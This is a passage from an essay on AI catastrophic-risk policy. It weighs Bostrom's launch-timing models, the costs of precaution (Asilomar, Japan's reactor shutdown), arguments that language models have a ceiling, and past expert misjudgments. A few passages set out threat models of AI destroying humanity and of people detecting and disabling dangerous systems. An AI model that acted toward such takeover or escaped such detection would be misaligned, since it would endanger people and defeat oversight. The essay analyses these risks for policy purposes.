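If advanced AI could cure diseases, a false alarm might also lead to deaths. In slides from August 2025, Jones summarises his earlier work on how much risk people should accept if AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but had a one-time chance of killing everyone. If extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer, the acceptable risk can be as high as 33%. If its value falls faster, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less, because the extra consumption is worth little compared with staying alive. But if AI would also halve death rates, people should accept a risk of about 25% even in this second case, because dying of cancer is as bad for them as being killed by AI.

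About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent most of those deaths. These deaths are central to Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He therefore compares AI development to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life when

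(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. The limit is that high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

Bostrom warns that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". The model leaves out any chance to make the system safer first. Most people would also refuse a gamble with a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying at once, even though the average outcome slightly favours taking it.

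### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, society can wait while researchers reduce the risk. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the safety work saves more expected years of life than people lose to ordinary deaths. His formula gives the following delays when every future year of life counts equally.

| Initial risk of extinction | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
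|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| **50%** | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| **80%** | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

At a 50% risk, the best delay is longest when safety work proceeds at a moderate pace. If the work is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay, and if it is very fast, it is soon done. In the model, launching is better than waiting even with a 50% chance of killing everyone, if research could reduce that chance by only 1% a year.

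Giving less weight to distant years in the model lengthens the delay, because a life of 1,400 years is then worth less. Assuming that people dislike gambling with their lives also lengthens it. Assuming a better quality of life after the launch shortens it, as does giving extra weight to people who are old or ill and may not live to see a later launch.

Bostrom also expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study, and much more slowly after the first year or so. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, provided the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

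He lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. A temporary ban might become permanent. If computers kept improving during the pause, AI might advance more abruptly when it ended. These are examples of Sunstein's objection that precautions create risks of their own.

Bostrom's figures concern superintelligence, and people disagree about whether language models can lead to it. If they can't, stopping their development would not deprive anyone of a 1,400-year life, and continuing it would not cause the catastrophe Bostrom describes. Both losses would be smaller. Continuing might lead to an epidemic started with a model's help, and stopping might delay new drugs by some years.

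### Whose lives count

Counting future people greatly changes the size of both losses. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that, for a utilitarian who wants to maximise total well-being, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

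The two papers are consistent. The earlier one noted that someone concerned mainly with existing people would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age, and the later one does that calculation. A government has to decide how much future people count before it can use either result. If it gives them even a little weight, Bostrom's short delays become hard to defend, because so many people might live in the future.

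In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström attacks Bostrom for leaving out future people. Bostrom says plainly that he has set them aside for later work, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" and thinks a philosopher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. He thinks a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before Bostrom publishes that later work, and he dreads policymakers taking Bostrom's paper literally.

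He also thinks the model misrepresents what living people want. Many care about their descendants and about humanity's survival, and few would accept a large chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He suggests the average person would find the question absurd. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but only for others who are already alive. He argues that this concern roughly cancels out because the young care about the old and the old care about the young.

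Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for a solid majority of the world's population. This is the hardest objection for Bostrom to meet, because a longer average life does not entitle a company to risk the lives of people who have refused. Consent is also a problem for delay, since people who are dying now and would want to take the chance have not agreed to wait, although waiting does not expose them to a new danger.

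### Preparing without stopping

The deaths Bostrom attributes to delay count against a precaution only if the precaution delays progress. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, progress slows if the extra computing power for safety comes from capability research, but if it comes from customers, they get less service for a while and new abilities still arrive without delay.

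In Gan's baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller. The best rule he tested that also slows capability research does at most one percentage point better. Gan assumed the 75% and 25% starting risks and the rate at which safety research works, so the results are not forecasts. But the model shows why the loss from preparation can't simply be estimated from the loss from delay.

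Research, testing and emergency plans mostly take money and staff time, and a government can stop paying for them if the danger looks smaller than expected. The loss from a false alarm is then limited to what it has already spent. A ban is harder to undo, because repealing it does not help patients who died waiting for a treatment, and the researchers may have moved elsewhere. A very large research programme would also be expensive. At 1% of GDP, it would use money that could save many lives in other ways.

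### A pause and a shutdown

Biologists paused some of their own research in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with safeguards, though they ruled out a few experiments. Riskier experiments required stricter safeguards, which included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

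The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the risks appeared smaller. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since then had harmed public health. The early safeguards may have helped, but the good record continued after officials relaxed them, which suggests that the original fear was largely a false alarm. The loss from it was small, since the voluntary pause lasted about eight months and covered only some experiments. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria.

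Japan's nuclear shutdown caused a much larger loss. After the accident at Fukushima in March 2011, the country's other reactors gradually stopped operating, and power companies replaced their output with electricity from imported fossil fuels. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that electricity prices rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. People there used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The researchers estimate that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with just over a quarter of Japan's population. That is slightly more than the 1,232 deaths they cite from the evacuation after the accident.

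The comparison alone does not prove that the shutdown was a mistake. The accident had already happened, so the deaths caused by closing the reactors should be weighed against the future accidents the closure might have prevented, which the study does not estimate. The study does establish that a restriction can cause deaths that are easy to miss. Doctors do not record the price of electricity as a cause of death, and researchers found these deaths only by comparing regions statistically.

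The biologists postponed experiments that nobody yet depended on, while Japan withdrew a source of power that people were using to heat their homes. Pausing before the release of a new AI model is closer to what the biologists did. Withdrawing models that hospitals already use would be closer to what Japan did, and the harm from withdrawing them will grow as more people come to depend on them.

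## Whether a limit can be known in advance

If a government knew that a paradigm would never become dangerous, it could skip the preparations and avoid all these costs. Some experts talk as if they know this about language models. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, and one respondent wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" People who give reasons to expect a limit usually offer a mathematical proof, point to something the paradigm lacks, or argue that progress is already slowing.

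### What a proof can rule out

A program that reads one number per step and has to answer within 1,000 steps can't reliably find the largest of 2,000 numbers, because it can't look at them all. No amount of training will change that. But this proof covers only programs with that restriction, so it remains valid but no longer applies if engineers allow 3,000 steps.

Language models have a similar restriction. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces, so some problems need too much calculation for it to answer immediately. It can do more by writing out its working first, and developers now train models to do this. A proof that a model cannot answer a problem immediately therefore does not apply when the model writes out its working.

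Some proofs rule out only perfect performance. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. For similar reasons, no program can find every flaw in every piece of software, but a program could still find the one flaw a criminal needs to attack a hospital.

A proof can make it nearly certain that a precisely defined system will never do a precisely defined task. Anyone who dismisses danger because of such a proof also has to show that future systems will fit the definition and that causing serious harm requires doing the task.

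### A missing ingredient

More often, critics argue that a paradigm lacks something intelligence needs. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, as their main example of someone who thinks these models will never learn to plan just by being made larger.

*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches people at learning from few examples, working reliably, adapting to new problems and having original ideas. Bouchard argues that language models mostly memorise, and cope only with problems close to those they have seen. For example, Apple researchers found that explaining how to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle did not improve a model's performance on it. Bouchard adds that models were poor at using computers,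 and that developers have no set of computer-use examples as large as the collection of books and web pages from which models learn language.

A missing ingredient sets a ceiling only if the ability depends on it and developers can neither add it nor find a substitute, as a person with a bad memory does by keeping a diary. One commenter, Nuño Sempere, told Bouchard that AI could automate all human labour while learning less efficiently than people do. Bouchard also wrote that no language model had produced a new scientific or theoretical insight, but models have since produced new insights in mathematics.

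The missing ingredient must also be necessary for harm. Bouchard thinks that only a system with all four abilities could plausibly take over the world. Even if that is true, a system without them might still help a novice alter a virus. An argument of this kind can greatly lower the estimated probability of some dangers while barely changing it for others.

### Slowing progress

Bouchard's post also describes signs that progress was slowing in October 2025. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had said that the gains from scaling up models' initial training had levelled off. The research group Epoch AI gave 2028 as its median estimate for when developers would run out of training data, and it expected the cost of computing power to slow growth too.

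Slowing progress doesn't always lead to a ceiling. Suppose a paradigm gains one unit of ability in its first year. If each year's gain is half the previous year's, the total never reaches 2. But if the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total passes 2 in the fourth year and eventually passes any level, although it takes more than 12,000 years to pass 10. After three years the totals are 1.75 and 1.83, a difference too small to detect with the rough measures available for AI.

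A slowdown can also end. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic began in October 2025, the month of Bouchard's post. Forecasts of continued growth have the same problem. Another respondent to the 2025 survey pointed out that anyone who extended Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller transistors, would eventually predict impossibly small ones. Trends are useful evidence about the next few years, but a claim about how far a paradigm can go also requires an explanation of why developers won't find another way to improve it.

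### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a very good argument for a ceiling might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters so much when someone concludes that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The probability of catastrophe is then

P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*).

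A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. One study Ord and colleagues cite estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In 1999 physicists calculated that a particle collider in New York had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one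 error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk they calculated.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument five years after the collider started running. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but anyone alive to check would find that it had survived, even if only by luck. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flaw in an argument for safety is a reason to doubt the estimate, but the danger may still be small.

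*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts. It mentions that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of a later collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure they had made no mistake.

For an AI paradigm, the estimates don't have to be nearly so extreme. Suppose someone has an argument for a ceiling that would put the probability of danger at 0.1%. The argument is 90% likely to be sound, and if it is unsound, the probability of danger is 20%. The total is

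0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 0.09% + 2% = 2.09%.

This total is just above the invented action threshold of 2%, whereas 0.1% is far below it. Almost all of the total comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the argument were instead a purported proof that danger was impossible, the total would still be 2%.

The 20% is the most disputable number, because it is the probability someone would assign to the danger without the argument. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* objects to people who assign substantial probabilities to implausible claims without offering substantial new evidence. Someone who would otherwise put the danger at 1% gets a total of only 0.19%, well below the threshold. That person can reasonably oppose preparing, but mainly because they already thought the danger improbable, and the argument for a ceiling contributes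 much less to their conclusion than it appears to.

Nobody can avoid such rough numbers altogether. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials when they warned against launching it. People often have to base decisions, including the decision to do nothing, on imprecise and disputed probabilities.

Allowing for mistakes should also make people who predict disaster less confident. If an argument implies a 99% chance of danger and the other two numbers stay the same, the overall estimate falls to about 91%. Ord and colleagues note that the adjustment raises the estimate in their cases only because the arguments they consider are for extremely low probabilities.

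A second argument reduces the doubt if it would still work when the first one fails. With two independent arguments, each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. If either argument, when sound, puts the chance of danger at 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 0.3%. But arguments for a ceiling often share an assumption, such as that developers will keep training models in roughly the same way, and they all fail if that assumption is wrong.

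### Expecting a plateau without knowing it

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, doubts that anyone can yet know whether language models will fall short. He was replying to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a different kind of algorithm to produce the most powerful AI. Nesov imagined developers training a language model with about 10²⁹ calculations within a few years. The model might be clumsy and unsuitable for many purposes, yet just capable enough to develop a better kind of AI within another year or two. He could find no argument that might make him mostly confident this would not happen.

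Byrnes did not want to argue about whether language models would reach AGI, a question he said took over too many conversations. His post was about what would happen if they did not. He said that researchers who gave that possibility more than a 10% chance should agree that it was worth thinking through.

Nesov replied that he did not consider it unlikely, but he thought it unlikely that anyone could know today that language models would very probably fall short. He would want to study anything that could settle the matter, but he thought people would have to run the experiment to find out. Byrnes largely accepted this. He expected language models to level off before they transformed the world, but without the "supremely high confidence and swagger" of critics such as LeCun and Marcus.

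Nesov also makes a strong claim, since he could have missed a good argument, and LeCun and Marcus think they have one. But Byrnes shows that people can expect a plateau without treating it as established. Someone who is 80% sure of a plateau has reason both to work on other paradigms and to prepare for the 20% chance that there isn't one.

### Seven years for a new paradigm

Byrnes had a longer argument with Bouchard, although both think that language models will not become AGI. Bouchard put the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%. Arguing that language models have a ceiling is not enough to defend such a low figure, because another paradigm might reach AGI. Bouchard therefore added that even if someone discovered the right paradigm soon, it was "extremely unlikely" to go from conception to a working AGI within seven years.

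Byrnes asked what Bouchard would have thought of a similar forecast in 2018, that a method known only from a research paper or two would attract hundreds of billions of dollars within seven years. The resulting systems would be able to pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Language models did all this, though the forecast would have sounded absurd. Byrnes took Bouchard to mean that the chance of going from obscure papers to AGI in seven years was under 10%, and he asked for a reason. Byrnes himself would start at about 50%, because some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more.

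Bouchard replied that the example somewhat favoured the other side. After seven years, language models had progressed a lot but were still not AGI, and even people who expected them to get there soon mostly predicted another two to seven years, or nine to fourteen in all. Bouchard also gave slower examples, such as neural networks' breakthrough in recognising images, which came roughly 40 years after the invention of backpropagation, a method for training them. LeCun published his own plan for human-level AI in 2022, and two years later he expected it to take at least another decade and "probably much more". Bouchard admitted that the result depends on which examples people choose, and that the claim about seven years was an intuition.

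The 10% figure was Byrnes's reading. Bouchard had given no number for this step and disliked making one up, because people take such numbers too seriously. But if the overall estimate is less than 0.1% and there is a 10% chance that someone has already had the right idea, the chance of turning that idea into AGI by 2032 must be below 1%. Byrnes suggested that the idea might already be ten years old and sitting in papers few people had read. "Yeah, maybe. Who knows?" Bouchard answered. That is sensible but hard to reconcile with an estimate below 0.1%. Byrnes said he would not have objected to an estimate below 20%.

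Bouchard thought it unwise for people to plan their entire lives around speculative scenarios. Byrnes said he wasn't doing so, since his median guess for AGI was somewhat later than 2032, but he defended making contingency plans. He described a reversal of Pascal's wager, in which people refuse to prepare for a risk because there is a slight chance that it won't happen, and called this "much, much dumber" than the original. He compared it to leaving a heater next to the curtains because nobody can guarantee that the house will burn down. He suggested that a 10% or 1% chance is often enough to justify working against a threat.

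The post was about when AGI might arrive, and Bouchard said that someone could accept all of it and still want to start preparing 50 or 100 years ahead. The post therefore claims a ceiling without dismissing the need to prepare. Byrnes apologised for getting off track, but still thought that readers would take the post as a reason not to hurry. His reversed wager is a good reply to anyone who reads it that way.

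AGI might arrive suddenly from a mixture of deep learning and symbolic AI, or emerge gradually from computer simulations of human brains around 2125. Bouchard's last question, which was harder to answer, was whether any preparation would make sense in both cases without a risk of making things worse. This raises a doubt about how much of the loss preparation would avert, and the doubt remains even if danger is more probable. It applies less to plans for epidemics or cyberattacks than to research on how to control one particular algorithm.

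### When an improvement becomes a new paradigm

Suppose a critic had said in 2021 that language models would never solve long mathematical problems. Developers then trained them to write out their reasoning, and the models began to solve such problems. Whether the critic was wrong depends on how the paradigm is defined. The critic was wrong if it means "large neural networks trained on text", but can say that developers succeeded by leaving the paradigm if it means "networks that only learn to predict the next word".

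In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the writer Scott Alexander lists several advances that could each mark the start of a new paradigm. The list starts with neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Training on people's ratings of answers, which led to chatbots, followed in 2022, and written reasoning in 2024. LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning but will not be a language model, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Either could be right about language models even if AGI builds on most of the same advances.

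A dispute over a paradigm's limits can't be settled if critics call every successful addition a new paradigm, or if enthusiasts count anything with a neural network in it as the same paradigm, even when developers succeed by adding exactly what critics said was missing. The fair solution is for critics to say in advance which changes would take a system outside their claim. "No network trained only to predict text will do this, whatever its size" is clear enough to test. But companies already train their models in other ways as well, so a government would learn little from it about the products it has to deal with. A claim that also covered those other training methods would be more useful but harder to support.

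The level of ability also needs a definition. Byrnes and Bouchard largely agreed about what language models could do, but disagreed about whether one could pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation. Byrnes thought a researcher could get a model through any reasonable version of the test with modest effort. Bouchard thought expert judges with unlimited time would expose any language model of 2025, for example by setting visual puzzles that people find easy.

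A government deciding whether to prepare needs to estimate the danger from any system that companies could build during the period it is planning for. It doesn't need to settle whether language models have a ceiling. In Nesov's scenario, a clumsy language model helps to design its own replacement, so the danger would arrive even if language models did have one.

### How much time a new paradigm would take

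Alexander's main point is that AGI isn't necessarily too far away to worry about, even if language models can never be AGI and a new paradigm is needed. Many people who accept those two claims conclude that it is.

He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. His figures fit the formula *r*/(*t* + *r*) for the chance of another advance within *r* years, where *t* is the number of years since the last advance of the same size. The chance is 25% when *r* is a third of *t*, and 50% when *r* equals *t*. The last row of the table applies the formula to an earlier advance on his list.

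| Advance needed | Years since the last one | 50% chance within | 25% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As large as the transformer** | 9 | 9 years | 3 years |
| **As large as deep learning** | 16 | 16 years | About 5 years |
| **As large as multi-layer networks** | 59 | 59 years | About 20 years |

Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs an advance as large as the transformer or deep learning should allow a 25% chance that it will come within three to five years. He points out that many people who trust language models expect AGI at about the same time.

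Lindy's Law uses only the dates of past breakthroughs and leaves out everything else people know about AI. It treats today as an ordinary moment in the gap between two breakthroughs, and the answer depends heavily on which breakthrough comes to mind first. Someone who thinks AGI needs an idea as fundamental as multi-layer networks gets a 25% chance within 20 years, rather than within three. The formula also gives the chance of some advance of the right size, but that advance might not supply what AGI needs. If AGI needs two or three such advances, it will probably take longer.

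Thorstad argues that new ideas may become harder to find, but Alexander thinks that growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for this, and that AI systems will soon help too. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but he says that developers spent most of that time scaling up and already have the computing power for the next paradigm. Commenting on Bouchard's post, titotal doubted how much would carry over to a new paradigm, because engineers have adapted so many of their tools to the current one. Bouchard added that researchers with unusual ideas struggle to get funding, so whoever has the right idea may be unable to pursue it.

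Alexander also predicts that companies will keep improving language models as long as that works. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try known alternatives, and then progress at the old rate. This assumes that one of the alternatives works. The success of language models is also one of the main reasons people expect powerful AI soon, so if the models stalled, it would be reasonable to expect AGI later.

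Even with these weaknesses, his argument shows that a ceiling on language models does not imply that there is plenty of time, though it doesn't show that language models are dangerous. If the danger comes from some other paradigm, preparations designed around language models may be useless when it arrives. One respondent to the 2025 survey thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

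### A plateau as a way to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a limit on AI in general. They start from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these premises must be false, so they ask how each could fail. In the story they call technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough. In the others, people ban further development, the systems' goals don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

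Technical plateau is a much stronger claim than a limit on language models. It covers every paradigm for a few thousand years, and it has to rule out both systems that might destroy humanity on their own and systems that terrorists could use to do so. In a later reply to critics, the three philosophers add that if fairly weak AI systems caused extinction over hundreds of years, this would not count as a plateau. Their plateau is therefore, by definition, below the level at which AI could destroy humanity, though it might still allow smaller disasters.

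They give three reasons to doubt it. AI systems might improve themselves, millions of systems with roughly human ability could be dangerous without superintelligence, and larger models have so far improved fairly predictably. They acknowledge arguments that language models can't learn to plan or will run out of human data, but think these may matter more for the next few decades than for thousands of years.

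They then estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each of the four stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is one in 10,000. To keep the total risk below 5%, someone who is 80% sure that either a technical plateau or a ban will save humanity must also be more than 75% sure that humanity would survive extremely powerful AI if neither happens. With the invented threshold of 2%, someone who is 90% sure of a plateau would have to be more than 80% sure that humanity would survive without one.

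Like Vredenburgh, the three philosophers see shifting the burden of proof as an advantage of this approach. But multiplying assumed probabilities doesn't provide evidence for them, and a sceptic can still ask why anyone should believe the original two premises. The philosopher Leonard Dung also pointed out that humanity might survive in a way not listed, for example because friendly AI systems restrain hostile ones. In reply, the three philosophers accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that this bound is far too high.

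A prediction of a plateau is also harder to defend over the long period they consider. A government planning for the next ten years can reasonably give a plateau a higher probability than they do, because the scientific barriers would have to hold for only that long. Missing ingredients and data shortages are better evidence over ten years, but the government would have to examine them again before relying on them for another ten.

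## Confident dismissals that proved wrong

Experts have often been sure that a technology could not do something that it later did. People who worry about AI like to cite these mistakes, but a list of failed predictions can't show how often such predictions fail, because it leaves out the ones that held up. The details of each case are more useful. Many of the experts were right about what they had studied but wrong when they extended their conclusions to things they hadn't. Most were making ceiling claims, which are claims about the limits of what a technology can do. They weren't arguing about whether to prepare for a danger, so these were not dismissals in the strict sense.

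### Rutherford and the chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists not to expect power from atoms. *Ernest Rutherford*, an online collection of his sayings, includes the version a Canadian newspaper printed the next month. In it, he called bombarding atoms "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said anyone who hoped to get cheap power by transforming them was "talking pure moonshine". He added that the knowledge might have practical value some day, but there was "no indication of it yet".

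Rutherford had good grounds. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in his laboratory, had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. A proton that hit a nucleus released far more energy than it carried, but almost all the protons missed. If, to use invented numbers, a hit releases 100 times the energy of one proton and one proton in a million hits, the machine uses 10,000 times as much energy as it releases. Rutherford was right about the method he knew, and nobody has run a power station this way.

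Leo Szilard, then a refugee in London, read about the speech and soon realised that neutrons, discovered only the year before, might succeed where protons failed. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The reaction would keep itself going, so nobody would have to supply energy for every hit.

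Szilard did not know which element would work, and German chemists did not split uranium until more than five years later. Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech, and nuclear power stations followed in the 1950s. Rutherford's reasoning about stray protons supported rejecting only one way of getting power from atoms, but he rejected all of them. Someone who shows that one AI paradigm has a ceiling and concludes that powerful AI is far away makes the same unsupported inference.

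Rutherford may not have believed the wider claim. The historian John Jenkin, in a paper about what the remark meant, argues that Rutherford was well aware of what nuclear energy might do. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as fearing that people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. But the University of Auckland's *Happy Birthday, Ernest Rutherford* describes him as seeing little practical use in his work until new discoveries changed his mind shortly before he died in 1937. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because if he had privately expected nuclear power, he would have had little to change his mind about. If Jenkin is right, the remark is less useful as an example of an expert misjudging a technology than as an example of how little experts' public remarks may reveal about what they think.

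### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the designers predicted 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 and spread fallout over 7,000 square miles. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, and many histories attribute the higher yield to the designers' mistaken assumption that one of them, lithium-7, would not react. If so, the test is a warning against ruling things out on theoretical grounds.

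Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, show that the explanation is false. When physicists at Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern programs, they found that lithium-7 had contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, the other main US weapons laboratory, independently got similar results. Physicists did know too little about lithium-7 at the time of the test. A paper published that day estimated how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, in one type of reaction, and by July Los Alamos had a figure for tritium production more than six times as high. But Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think that nobody may ever fully understand the real cause.

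Castle Bravo's designers had also considered its high yield possible. Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, gives 6 megatons as the highest prediction, but Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, cite a telegram sent eleven days before the test in which the designers gave an upper limit of about 15 megatons. They did not expect such a yield but said that safety plans should allow for it. The policy for the test was to plan for the highest possible yield when protecting personnel and for the most probable yield when protecting equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, assumed an even larger explosion when deciding how far away aircraft should stay, and Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

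The dismissal that mattered most came at a briefing around midnight before the test, when the commanders concluded that no fallout should reach the nearby atolls of Rongelap and Rongerik. They expected the low-altitude winds to be so light that fallout would need 12 to 15 hours to get there. Long before then, any dust would sink into the trade winds, which blew the other way. But fallout reached inhabited islands within hours, and about 665 islanders received too much radiation.

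Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the commanders were right about the low winds. The fallout came from the top of the mushroom cloud, which spread over a huge area far above those winds. A more accurate prediction of the yield would not have protected the islanders, because a bomb of the expected size would also have contaminated the atolls. When a 7-megaton bomb exploded at Bikini that April, its cloud grew to 45 miles across in ten minutes.

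Wellerstein describes a warning that the planners missed. In 1952 the United States had exploded another large hydrogen bomb on a coral reef. It produced a lot of fallout, but the wind carried the fallout over the open sea and the only monitors seem to have been on islands, so many planners believed there had been very little. They had mistaken a lack of measurements for evidence of safety. The planners allowed for an error in the predicted yield but not for one in their reasoning about fallout. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg want people to include such errors of reasoning in their estimates.

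### A proof and a guess about perceptrons

The best-known case in AI involves a correct proof and a bad guess. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network for recognising patterns. A perceptron runs many small tests on a picture, multiplies each result by a weight and adds up the products. If the total is above a threshold, it outputs yes. Training adjusts the weights. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) worked out mathematically what such machines can and cannot do.

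One of their theorems concerns whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, when each of the perceptron's tests can examine only a small patch of the picture. A long figure in two pieces can be designed so that redrawing either end alone joins the pieces, but redrawing both ends leaves them separate. The perceptron should answer no to the original figure, yes if only one end changes, and no if both do.

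Let the threshold be 0, and suppose the original figure scores −1, so the perceptron correctly answers no. Redrawing either end alone has to raise the score above 0, so suppose each change adds 2. No single test covers both ends, so redrawing both adds 4 and brings the score to 3. The perceptron then answers yes, although the figure is in two pieces. Any other numbers that give the right answers for the first three figures lead to the same error, so no amount of training can fix it.

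The 1969 proof still holds, but only for machines that fit the definition. Minsky and Papert pointed out that it would not apply if one of the tests could look at the whole picture. It also did not cover networks with additional layers, in which later units combine the results of earlier ones. Minsky and Papert had no proof about those networks, only what they called their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), an announcement in *Quote Origin* of an article tracing the phrase, calls this judgment the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology.

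Minsky and Papert's guess was reasonable. Rosenblatt's perceptrons had a training method guaranteed to find suitable weights if any existed, and nobody had an equivalent for networks with several layers. They also called their view an intuition and thought researchers should find out whether it was correct.

*Parallel Distributed Processing*, a 1986 book that helped revive neural networks, described a small multilayer network that learned to tell whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, were different. A single-layer network cannot do this, because changing either input should change the answer but changing both should not. It cannot recognise connected figures for much the same reason. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, notes that the multilayer network needed 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle to learn this trivial task. Sceptics could reasonably find that unimpressive, but developers later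 used the same general method, backpropagation, to train far larger networks, including today's language models.

Minsky and Papert were right that the perceptron's convergence guarantee would not carry over to networks with several layers, but they were wrong to expect little from a training method without one. Backpropagation can settle on weights that are not the best available, but developers use it anyway because the weights it finds are usually good enough.

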